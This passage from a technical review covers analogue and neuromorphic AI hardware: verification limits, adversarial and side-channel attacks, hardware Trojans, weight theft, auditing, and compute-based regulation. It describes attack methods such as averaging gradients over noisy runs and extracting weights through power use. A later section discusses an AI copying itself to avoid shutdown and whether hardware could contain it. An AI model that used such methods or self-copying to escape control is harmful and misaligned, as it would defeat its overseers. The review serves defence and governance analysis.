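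Digital weights also make hardware faults easier to list, because a flipped bit turns one known value into another. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that either proves no bit-flip attack can succeed or identifies every vulnerable parameter.

No programming choice does the same for an analogue chip. If its errors follow a bell curve, they have no firm upper limit, so a proof has to assume a range. Only measurements can show how many chips have errors within that range.

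### The argument from idealised machines

A group of mathematicians has argued the opposite, that analogue computing could in principle be more trustworthy than digital computing. They study inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical scan from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many images fit the measurements, so the usual methods choose the one that minimises some quantity, such as the sum of the absolute pixel values.

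A problem with two unknowns shows the difficulty. The task is to find x₁ and x₂ such that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| is as small as possible. For positive a₁ and a₂, the answer (x₁, x₂) is (1/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, 1/a₂) if a₂ is larger. When both are close to 1, a tiny change in either one can switch the answer from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1).

The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, must produce an output after a finite number of steps. If it receives a₁ and a₂ digit by digit, and all the digits so far agree, it can't determine which is larger. Whatever it outputs, some continuation of the digits makes that output badly wrong.

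*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proves that, for two common reconstruction methods, no Turing machine can solve all problems of a given size to any requested accuracy. Training a neural network on a digital computer doesn't avoid this limit.

In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), the same three mathematicians consider a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an imaginary computer that stores real numbers with infinitely many digits and adds, multiplies or compares them in a single step. It can therefore check directly whether a₁ is larger than a₂. They prove that one algorithm on such a machine can solve every real-valued inverse problem of a given size. Problems with complex numbers, which occur in magnetic resonance imaging, need a modified formulation.

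Their later *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) connects this to regulation. If the law requires an AI system to compute its answers in a way people can trace and rely on, the choice of hardware may decide whether any algorithm can comply. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) also cites uncomputable functions as a limit of digital hardware. It suggests that analogue designs could be more trustworthy by some measures, though it accepts that noise remains a challenge.

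Real analogue chips are nothing like a Blum-Shub-Smale machine. Suppose a phase-change chip stores a₁ and a₂ as 10.00 and 10.01 µS. By the formula given earlier, programming noise has a standard deviation of about 0.86 µS at this level, so either device is almost equally likely to end up with the higher conductance. An ordinary digital computer, with about 16 digits, compares the two numbers correctly, so the analogue chip fails on a much easier case than those a Turing machine fails on.

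Boche and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their paper on real-number hardware, they accept that no such machine exists and that the model is unsuitable for judging current analogue chips. They also report earlier proofs that a Blum-Shub-Smale machine meets the same barrier as a Turing machine if its inputs are inexact. They reply that inexact inputs take away the machine's main strength, exact storage. But scanner measurements and stored conductances are always inexact. Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026), with Kutyniok as a co-author, state that nobody can build a Blum-Shub-Smale machine and that it is still unknown how closely practical hardware can approach one.

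More generally, Ulmann and colleagues argue that an analogue machine whose results must survive small disturbances can compute the same functions as a digital one (see the first section). They add that the memory a Turing machine needs corresponds to how precisely an analogue machine must hold its quantities. Calculations that take a lot of digital memory would therefore need very precise analogue signals, which noisy devices can't provide.

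The limit on Turing machines also concerns a different task from verifying a trained network. It rules out a single solver that handles every inverse problem of a given size with guaranteed accuracy. If a network has known weights and replaces negative sums with zero, a digital computer can always determine whether any input in a specified range changes the answer, though the number of cases may make this take a long time.

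## Attacks on inputs and on the hardware

Most of the errors described so far are accidental. An attacker can look for the inputs or faults that do the most harm, so a chip that tolerates random errors well may still be easy to attack.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. To find one, an attacker calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each input value instead of each weight, then moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

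In the braking example, weights of 0.5 and −1.0 and inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of −0.20, and the car brakes when the output is below −0.18. Raising the first input by 0.014 and lowering the second by the same amount gives −0.179, so the car doesn't brake. In networks with many inputs, the change to each input can be even smaller, because the changes all push the output in the same direction and their effects add up. If a unit has 784 inputs with weights of equal size, a well-chosen pattern of changes moves its weighted sum 28 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size.

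Errors in an analogue chip's weights can stop such an attack if it barely works, because the attacker calculated it with different weights, but they can also make an attack easier. If the chip's second weight is really −1.05, the altered inputs give −0.193 and the car still brakes, although changing each input by 0.03 would make the attack succeed. If the second weight is −0.95, a change of only 0.004 to each input would be enough.

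### An experiment on a phase-change chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this idea on a real analogue chip for the first time. They ran a small ResNet on IBM's HERMES chip to classify CIFAR-10 images, and used three attacks:

- PGD follows the gradient in repeated small steps and limits how far each pixel may move.
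- Square tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that raise the loss.
- OnePixel changes a single pixel or a handful of them.

Square and OnePixel don't use the gradient. The team compared five platforms, whose accuracy without an attack was as follows.

| Platform | Accuracy in % |
| --- | --- |
| Original network in software | 88.42 |
| Network after hardware-aware training, in software | 87.80 |
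| Simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56 |
| Simulated analogue chip | 84.85 |
| HERMES chip | 84.31 |

The team measured each attack's success rate as the share of images classified correctly without an attack that the platform gets wrong under attack. The measure seems fair to networks of different quality, since PGD's success rate stayed between 85% and 86% as one network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88% during training.

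All three attacks succeeded least often on the analogue chip, HERMES, more often on the digital chip, and most often on the original network. The comparison slightly favours HERMES, because the team prepared the attacks on it using a simulation but attacked every other platform directly. However, the simulated chip resisted direct attacks about as well as the real one resisted the prepared attacks, so this advantage probably explains little of the difference.

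To find the source of the protection, the team simulated one kind of noise at a time, adjusting each to reduce accuracy by the same amount. Noise that stayed fixed after the weights were written protected the network as well as noise that changed during use, which is evidence against the explanation that attacks fail because the chip never gives exactly the same output twice. The size and type of the noise mattered much more than whether it changed. Noise added to a column's output regardless of the input gave more protection than noise in the weights, whose effect depends on the input.

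The protection also depends on errors that engineers are trying to remove. Weight noise alone matched the chip's resistance to attacks only when it lowered accuracy by about 5%, and noise that lowered accuracy by 1% or 2.5% helped much less. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices improve.

They also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, far too many for HERMES, which holds 4.2 million weights. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attacks again succeeded less often on the simulated analogue chip than on the other platforms. But some of the altered sentences were barely readable (the opening of one question changed from "Do you want to see" to "Dodo want go see see"), so the result may not apply to attacks that use natural wording.

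### Attackers with access to the hardware

Lammie and colleagues also considered an attacker with full access to the chip. They ran 2,000 multiplications on each crossbar to estimate the weights it was actually using, recorded the inputs to every layer and calculated the gradient digitally. Attacks prepared this way succeeded more often on HERMES than those prepared in simulation, but less often than equivalent attacks on the digital chip.

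Earlier simulations were less encouraging. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated a CIFAR-10 classifier on RRAM crossbars. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights. In the black-box attack shown here, the attacker trains copies of the network on its outputs and uses those copies to design the altered images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

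| Attack | Limit | Digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker has access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | 1 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| White-box | 2 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Black-box | 4 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

When attackers had access to the crossbar, the network lost most of its protection against white-box attacks and became more vulnerable to the black-box attack than it was on digital hardware.

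Lammie and colleagues argue that attacks made for one analogue chip are not useful against many others. Roy's results support this only in part. White-box attacks transferred poorly between crossbar designs, but the black-box attack reduced accuracy to below 2% even on two designs the attacker had not prepared it for.

Analogue noise also causes problems for adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network learns from adversarial inputs. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that such networks lost about twice as much accuracy on ordinary inputs as other networks did when moved to simulated crossbars. The crossbars improved accuracy under white-box attack by 5 to 10%, but only when the attacker made larger changes to the inputs than the network had seen in training.

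### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. The network looks robust until someone finds those inputs another way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

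Against random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs:

g = (1/n) Σ_k ∇L_k(x),

where ∇L_k(x) is the gradient for input x in run k, and n is the number of runs. Averaging divides the random part by √n. If the random part is five times as large as the true gradient, 100 runs reduce it to half the size of the true gradient, and the attacker can follow the result.

Two of the defences that Athalye's team reduced to 0% accuracy also appear in Roy's comparison. One randomly switches off neurons, and the other randomly resizes and pads images. Both did better than the crossbar against a white-box attacker unaware of the defence. Athalye's team allowed larger changes to the images when attacking at least the first defence, but a good result against an unaware attacker is clearly weak evidence that a defence works.

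On an analogue chip, repeated runs average out read noise but not programming noise. The average therefore approaches that chip's own gradient, which is what an attacker targeting it needs. To fool a whole fleet, the attacker could average over several chips.

Lammie and colleagues dealt with part of this objection. Gradient masking can't explain why Square and OnePixel failed more often, because neither uses gradients. Estimating the weights from 2,000 multiplications also averages out much of the read noise. But the team reports no attack that averages gradients over repeated queries, and *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes checks for hidden gradients as a requirement for research on random defences. Noise can also hinder attacks that don't use gradients, because a random fluctuation may hide whether a change to the image helped. A stronger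 attack that repeats each query might do better, so the chip's resistance to a determined attacker remains uncertain.

The question is still open. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, report that hardware-aware training significantly improves robustness, even when engineers know little about the chip's errors in advance. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlikely Hero*, propose using the imperfections of optical chips as a built-in defence.

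*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a privacy attack that averages over hardware noise. Model inversion reconstructs inputs typical of a class, such as a face that a recognition system has learned. In simulated RRAM spiking networks, weight noise made the reconstructions worse, but changes to the neurons' thresholds made them up to 51.8% more similar to real images by a standard measure. Two chips with similar accuracy could therefore leak very different amounts of private information.

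### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Without any attack, accuracy on HERMES was 4.1 points lower than for the original network in software, which raised the error rate by about a third, from 11.6% to 15.7%. The simulated language model lost 4.2 points. In Roy's simulations, the crossbar in the table above lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10, 7.1 on ImageNet and 15.9 on CIFAR-100.

A buyer choosing analogue hardware for its robustness would have to weigh this loss against the risk of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds on 50% of eligible images on the digital chip and 40% on HERMES. With the accuracies in the first table, HERMES would then classify more images correctly overall only if attackers altered more than about 24% of them. Analogue hardware could still be the better choice at a lower share if errors caused by attackers did much more damage than ordinary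 ones, but the buyer should also consider dedicated defences on digital hardware.

### Leaks through power and timing

An attacker who can measure a chip may learn about its network without reading its memory. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reports that power leakage has the strongest experimental support of the physical threats to neuromorphic hardware. Evidence from real analogue chips is still scarce.

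A crossbar's current depends directly on its conductances. If only input 1 of the small crossbar is active, only the four devices on its row carry current, and the total current reveals the sum of their conductances, 33 µS. Four devices at the minimum of 2 µS would contribute 8 µS. The remaining 25 µS corresponds to a total weight of 2.5, the combined size of the input's two weights, 0.5 and 2.0. Merkel (2022) found in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* that power use can reveal such totals, which can make attacks on inputs more efficient because they help to show which inputs affect the loss most.

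Power use can also reveal a network's design. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, simulated an RRAM chip and worked out the type, order and size of every layer of a small image classifier from the chip's power use. The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues cites measured evidence from a digital Nvidia accelerator built on a reprogrammable chip, where researchers recovered network layouts from voltage fluctuations with an error rate below 1%. Timing can leak information too, because the read time of some phase-change memories depends on the stored value.

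Recovering the exact weights is much harder, at least on digital hardware. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free power measurements. Copying a simple eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 recordings, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. Part of the difficulty comes from rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which a crossbar doesn't use, so these figures may not apply to analogue chips.

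Designers can defend a chip by making its power use depend less on its data. In simulation, one method that hides writes to ferroelectric memory added only 0.2% to energy use. Protecting the computation can require far more energy. The survey lists two methods that raised a digital in-memory chip's energy use by 90% and 356%, which could cancel the energy saving that justified using the chip.

### Deliberate faults

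Attackers can also disturb a chip with heat, voltage changes or lasers. In the NeuroHammer attack, repeated access to some RRAM cells heats their neighbours until the stored values change. In simulations, 70% of targeted cells flipped after fewer than 10,000 accesses. According to the survey, this result depends strongly on the cells' shape, material and spacing, and nobody had yet confirmed it on a physical crossbar.

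Checksums can detect some faults. An extra column stores the sum of the weights in each row, so its output should equal the sum of the other outputs. In the small crossbar, the extra weights would be 2.5 and 0.5, and the extra output would be 0.65, which equals −0.20 + 0.85. If a fault changes the first output to −0.17, the two original columns' outputs add up to 0.68, which differs from the extra output by 0.03.

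Analogue noise limits this defence. In the earlier example, ordinary read noise gave the first output a standard deviation of about 0.025. The check must tolerate differences of that size, so it could miss a small deliberate fault. Larger faults are easier to correct. The survey describes a design for ferroelectric and resistive memories in which two checksum blocks restored over 90% of model accuracy, with a moderate delay.

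### Tampering during manufacture

A hardware Trojan is a hidden circuit added during design or manufacture. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) designed one that fits within a single spiking neuron. A special input makes the neuron fire permanently, which disrupts the network's answers. On a reprogrammable test chip, the Trojan used 0.138% of the logic and 0.028% of the power, according to the survey. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss it because the trigger doesn't occur in normal data.

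Attackers can also use Trojans to steal weights. In a simulated attack on an analogue accelerator, a Trojan that switched off selected converters let the attacker recover more than 90% of the weights from the accelerator's power use. Tampering is harder to spot on analogue chips because random noise and differences between devices can hide its effects.

The attack by Raptis and colleagues assumes that the chip's supplier also trains the network and decides which physical neuron performs which task. A buyer can make the attack harder by training the network elsewhere and controlling that assignment. Circuits that detect neuron faults might also detect a neuron that never stops firing. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) proposes choosing where to store the weights to reduce the harm from power leakage and from defects introduced by a manufacturing insider.

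### Weights that remain without power

Phase-change, resistive and flash devices keep their weights when the power is off, so a stolen or discarded chip still holds its network. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) warns that someone with access to a chip during the manufacturer's testing could easily extract its weights. Drift offers little protection, because a thief can correct the average loss of conductance, and in the most uniform phase-change devices described earlier, the remaining error after a month is only about 9% per weight.

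Memory that needs power to retain data is safer, but traces of the data can remain after the power is cut. Transistors in SRAM age differently depending on the data they hold. The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues describes measurements on several commercial devices with SRAM, where the state of the memory when it was switched on again revealed some of the old data.

One defence scrambles the stored weights so that they are useless without a secret key. Researchers tested 176 versions of 14 such schemes with fixed keys and undid 90% of them within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day. Encryption is a stronger option, and *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* describes an array that generates its own keys and computes on encrypted data. But the paper warns that keeping the key on the chip doesn't stop attacks that exploit power use, timing or deliberately induced faults. An owner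 can also erase a chip before discarding it, though this doesn't help if the chip is stolen while in use.

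## Auditing and regulating networks held in physical hardware

Suppose a car with an analogue vision chip fails to brake and someone is hurt. An investigator would want to know which weights the chip held at that moment, whether other cars have the same fault, and why the network gave the answer it did. How much the investigator can find out depends largely on how the weights got onto the chip. If they were loaded from a file, there is a digital master copy. If the system was trained in the loop, there is a file of settings that fit one device. If the chip keeps learning in use, there may be no up-to-date file.

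### Obtaining the weights

If the manufacturer loaded the weights onto the chip from a file, the investigator has the intended weights and must measure how far the chip's weights differ from them. With two devices per weight and ten reads of 1 microsecond each, reading 4 million weights one device at a time takes 80 seconds, and reading a billion takes 5.6 hours. In the phase-change model used earlier, a device meant to hold 12 µS is typically off by 0.94 µS, so a reading of 18 µS, after correction for drift, suggests a broken device or deliberate tampering.

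The chip's outputs also depend on column gains, offsets and wire resistance. An auditor can capture these effects with the method Lammie and colleagues used to estimate the effective weights of HERMES. The method needs direct access to the arrays, which manufacturers have good reason to block because a thief could use it too. A test mode that opens only with a key would be a reasonable compromise.

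An auditor can usually obtain the settings of a system trained in the loop easily, but can learn little from them without the device or a detailed record of its behaviour, such as the 500,000 measurements that Zhao and colleagues collected for their optical chip.

If a chip keeps learning after it ships, the weights recorded at the factory are out of date after the first update. An auditor can export the current weights exactly from a digital chip such as Loihi 2, but has to measure them on an analogue array.

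### Copying the system

Copies let an investigator run long or destructive tests without disturbing the original. Loading the master file onto 60 new chips gives 60 samples of the design, each with its own programming errors. If three also fail to brake, the fault probably affects about one car in 20. If none do, it probably affects fewer than one in 20, but the original chip may still have it.

Kiener and colleagues point out that variation between chips also makes audits for bias less reliable. Suppose the digital version of a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, and on analogue chips each group's rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between the groups then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and on about one chip in 13 the rates differ by more than 5 points, even though the design is unbiased.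 An auditor who tests a single chip could miss this or wrongly reject the whole product.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues showed that the settings of a system trained in the loop can work badly on another device of the same design. An investigator could train a second device to imitate the first one's outputs, but the two would match mainly on inputs like those used in that training, so a rare failure in the first device could easily be absent from the second.

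An exact copy of a digital chip that keeps learning must include its weights, its membrane potentials, its learning traces and the state of any random-number generator. An analogue chip may hold some of these as capacitor voltages, which disappear when the power goes off.

### Freezing it

The weights on a chip loaded from a file still change, even though the chip doesn't learn. The conductance of phase-change devices drifts even without power. If an accident happens one day after the weights are written and an investigator measures them 30 days later, a device with a drift coefficient of 0.049 will have lost another 15% of its conductance since the accident. If the weights were already six months old when the accident happened, the further loss is below 1%.

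Automatic maintenance can destroy more evidence than drift does. If the car recalibrates at start-up, switching it on replaces the correction factors that were in use during the accident. The investigator has to disable recalibration and rewriting before restoring power. Settings trained in the loop can stay fixed while the device around them changes, so the investigator should also record temperature and alignment before anyone moves the equipment.

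Turning off the learning rule freezes the weights of a digital chip that learns in use, but also stops it from adapting. A developer could instead collect the updates, test them together and release them as a numbered version. This works well if every chip receives the same digital weights, but analogue chips that have learned separately each need their own test.

### Replaying an incident

An investigator can replay a failure on a digital chip by restoring the saved state and supplying the same inputs, and can expect the same answer if the timing and order of operations also match. The same replay on an analogue chip gives a range of answers. If read noise causes a failure once in 1,000 runs, the investigator needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reproducing the failure shows only that noise could have caused the original one.

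A record of the converter outputs is much better evidence. Everything after the analogue-to-digital converter is ordinary digital calculation, which the investigator can repeat exactly. In the braking example, the correct output is −0.20 and the car brakes below −0.18. If the log contains −0.17, the digital controller worked properly and the analogue part caused the failure. The investigator can't use this method to locate an error inside a system that keeps its signals analogue from one layer to the next.

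An accident is hardest to replay on a chip that has kept learning since. The investigator needs the chip's state from just before the accident, or an earlier state and every input from then until the accident, in order. On an analogue array, repeating those inputs wouldn't recreate the same weights, because every write adds a new random error.

### Explaining a decision

In the braking example, input 1 contributes 0.10 to the correct output and input 2 contributes −0.30. On the chip with one device at 11 µS instead of 12, input 2 contributes only −0.27. The investigator needs to know why the car didn't brake, but an explanation based on the master file alone would only show why it should have braked.

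The investigator can narrow down the cause by running the recorded inputs through the master file and then through the measured weights, both in exact arithmetic. If the master file gives the wrong answer, the problem is in the training or the design. If only the measured weights give the wrong answer, they were probably written incorrectly or have drifted. If both give the right answer, the cause is probably something the weights don't include, such as read noise or a faulty readout circuit. A system trained in the loop may have only an approximate digital model for comparison.

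Kiener and colleagues distinguish between explaining individual processing steps and explaining how a system's parts work together. They consider digital systems better for explaining individual steps, but suggest that future brain-like analogue systems could have specialised modules whose roles are easier to understand. That advantage would come from the modules, which engineers can also build into digital networks.

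According to Kashif and colleagues, working out what a spiking network responded to could mean comparing spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond intervals. They propose studying the network's rhythms and stable patterns of activity instead. But some spiking systems are easy to explain. In the object recogniser that Hajizada and colleagues ran on Loihi 2, the first neuron to fire identifies the stored example that decided the answer.

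### What to log

The table gives rough costs for a vision chip with 1 million weights and two devices per weight. The chip processes 30 small colour images per second, and its converters produce 1 million 8-bit outputs per image.

| Record | Cost | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Master file and software version | About 1 MB, once | Gives the intended network |
| Temperature, age of the weights and correction factors | A few kilobytes per recalibration | Shows how the chip was set up |
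| Input images | 16 GB per hour | Lets others rerun the incident |
| Converter outputs | 108 GB per hour | Locates errors in the analogue part |
| Measurement of every device | 2 MB, and 20 seconds out of service | Gives the actual conductances |

A car doesn't need to keep all of this. A buffer that holds the last 30 seconds of images and converter outputs takes about 1 GB, and a crash or emergency stop could trigger a permanent copy. But sending every converter output to external memory brings back some of the data traffic that analogue computing was meant to avoid.

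For chips that learn in use, Kashif and colleagues propose logging the share of weights that change in a given period:

weight-change ratio = number of weights changed / total number of weights.

Many neuromorphic chips can reportedly set a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight, so logging these changes adds little overhead and doesn't reveal the weights. A sudden rise in the share of weights flagged could signal new learning or tampering. But this share doesn't reflect the size of each change or which weights it affects. Far fewer than 1% of devices stuck at their maximum can harm a large image classifier, so an alarm set at 1% could miss a serious problem. The flags would also miss drift, which changes weights without a learning rule.

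Logs also conflict with privacy. Kiener and colleagues see an advantage in analogue chips that process data on the spot without storing it, but a log of street scenes would store faces and number plates. They also warn that analogue hardware is hard to reprogram, which could make it difficult to honour a person's legal right to have their data erased. This is less of a problem for crossbars, whose devices can be rewritten. With a master copy, a developer can retrain the network without that person's data and reload it. If a chip has learned from unrecorded data, the developer can only return it to an earlier state.

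### Mortal computation

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes low-power analogue hardware that learns to use the peculiarities of its own components. What it learns is hard to copy and is "mortal", meaning that it is lost when the hardware fails. This knowledge can be passed to a newer machine only by training that machine to imitate the old one's outputs, which is slow. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, described earlier, for training hardware of this kind.

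Digital copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 in three copies, and training each copy on different data gives changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three, and each copy benefits from the data used to train the others. This works because the weight has the same role in every copy. In analogue systems trained separately, the corresponding weight might compensate for a local fault in one device and do something else in another.

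Copying a file with a few billion weights takes minutes. But Büchel and colleagues needed more than nine days on 96 GPUs to train a copy of Phi-3-mini to imitate the original, even though the copy started with the original's weights.

Hinton infers that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. He thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so he sees the most urgent research question as how to ensure that it never wants to. The argument about copying supports the claim about fast learning but is not evidence about what such a system would want.

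A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI Copies Really Learn and Share Instantly?"), makes two objections. The first is that digital copies don't always calculate exactly the same results, because rounding and the order of operations vary between machines. This matters little, because averaging weight changes doesn't require identical results. The second objection is that today's chatbots don't update their weights during conversations, since most learning takes place before release. This fairly corrects the idea that everything one chatbot learns reaches all the others at once, but developers already combine weight changes from many processors during training.

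The contrast with analogue hardware is also weaker in practice than in theory. Most commercial analogue chips run weights loaded from digital files, so another chip with the same intended network can replace a broken one. Even without a file, people can often recover much of what a crossbar has learned by reading its conductances, as in the 2020 IBM study. Mortality, the loss of a network when its hardware fails, is a serious obstacle mainly for systems that depend on physical effects nobody has measured.

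*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) defines mortal computation only as computation that isn't immortal, and counts all computer programs as immortal. By that definition, a crossbar's master file is immortal, but the slightly different function each chip computes may not be. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that the link between knowledge and hardware could be useful, and that artificial general intelligence may require it.

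### Difficult copying as a safety measure

Kiener and colleagues argue that analogue hardware could make advanced AI easier to contain. A system might copy itself to other machines to avoid being switched off, which would be much harder if its weights worked on only one device. They add that analogue systems are easier to confine to a narrow task and harder to merge with one another, which could prevent dangerous new abilities. They therefore consider analogue AI safer where such abilities might be catastrophic, but prefer digital AI where a system must follow rules precisely.

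The argument about copying doesn't apply to a chip with a digital master file, because a system that gained access to the file could copy it. Some analogue chips also aren't confined to one task, since a crossbar can receive new weights and usually works with a programmable digital processor. The protection may be real for systems trained in place, but if a dangerous system can't be copied, investigators can't preserve a copy for study, and developers can't test a correction on one copy before applying it to the rest.

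### Counting operations

Many AI rules use the amount of computation as a rough measure of risk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this is attractive. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which are easy to count, hard to hide and possible to withhold. The researchers also warn that progress in hardware could weaken such rules.

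Kashif and colleagues believe that neuromorphic hardware already exposes three gaps in regulation: thresholds that count operations, audits that assume fixed weights, and data rules that assume training ends before use. Their main example of the threshold gap is the 3-billion-parameter language model on IBM's NorthPole cards mentioned earlier, which produced 28,356 tokens per second using 672 watts. It produced 72.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100.

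The example doesn't support their conclusion. NorthPole is digital, so its operations are easy to estimate. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, it performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The energy comparison is also skewed in NorthPole's favour, because it handled 28 requests at once with 4-bit signals, while the H100 handled one at a time with 16-bit signals. Most importantly, the thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, so the efficiency of the chip that later runs it is irrelevant.

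Two US measures they cite are no longer in force. The 2023 executive order, which required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, was revoked in January 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation of January 2025, along with its controls on the weights of the most advanced models.

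The EU's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, defined as operations involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this excludes analogue multiplication and digital integer arithmetic. In mixed-precision training, the array does two of the three main steps, the forward and backward multiplications, so a literal count would miss about two thirds of the operations. By that count, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ equivalent operations would only just reach the threshold.

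For now this gap is theoretical. Even the largest analogue training run described earlier, which was a simulation, used about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one five-millionth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Regulators could close the gap by counting each multiplication in a crossbar as the digital operation it replaces, but a vibrating plate or a light-scattering material has no obvious digital equivalent.

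Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require manufacturers to publish the energy used per answer. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs at similar accuracy. Publishing these figures would help buyers, but energy use is a poor measure of risk because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when it uses less energy.

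Their concerns about weights and data are more convincing, but they apply to any network that keeps learning while in use, whatever the hardware. An ordinary GPU that keeps updating its network raises the same questions about consent and certification. The most common kind of neuromorphic chip still has fixed weights trained on a GPU, and it raises few of these questions.

### European rules for high-risk systems

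The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy. The Act doesn't require every copy to give identical outputs, but average accuracy across all chips can be high even when a few chips are very inaccurate. A manufacturer of analogue chips should therefore state the minimum accuracy of any chip it sells, at the end of the longest interval allowed between recalibrations.

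Kiener and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the Act. Under Article 9, on risk management, they expect analogue systems to need more frequent checks and clear limits on where people may use them. Under Article 14, on human oversight, operators would need simple tolerances, on-the-spot tests and instructions for handling failed tests. Under Article 15, manufacturers would have to provide evidence that a system remains stable as it ages and its surroundings change.

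The Act allows for learning after sale. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not. A provider could specify in advance which weights may change, how much accuracy may change and which tests the chip must pass. Planned recalibration could probably fall under the same provision. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, but they don't have to record every internal signal.

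Cars and aircraft are largely outside these requirements because they have their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it updates those laws.

### US export rules

US export rules once had a separate category for analogue chips. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) lists it among the limits introduced in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, replaced those limits with criteria that its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes as simplified.

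The August 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and a total processing performance of at least 4,800. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their area. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) describes this limit as a way to stop buyers from combining many small chips. The entry lists neural and in-memory processors as examples but no longer mentions analogue units. Most analogue chips include some digital processing, so the entry could cover them, but it is less clear how to count their analogue operations.

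The performance score is roughly trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. If the Mythic M1's 25 trillion operations count as 8-bit, it scores 200, far below either limit. Mythic is aiming for 120 trillion operations per second per watt in its next generation. At that efficiency, a chip using only 5 watts would score 4,800 by the same calculation. The company would then need to know whether BIS counts analogue operations and how many bits it assigns to each.

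National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for exporters who know a data centre will give companies based in China, or certain other places, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals 2,500 chips with a score of 4,800 each.

Analogue hardware could also weaken these controls because it can be made with older processes. The rules presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, but only if the chips are made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or use non-planar transistors. TetraMem's MLX200 uses a 22-nanometre process. No analogue chip made with older equipment has yet come close to training leading models, but if one could, the small number of advanced factories would be a less effective point of control.

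### Safety standards for cars and aircraft

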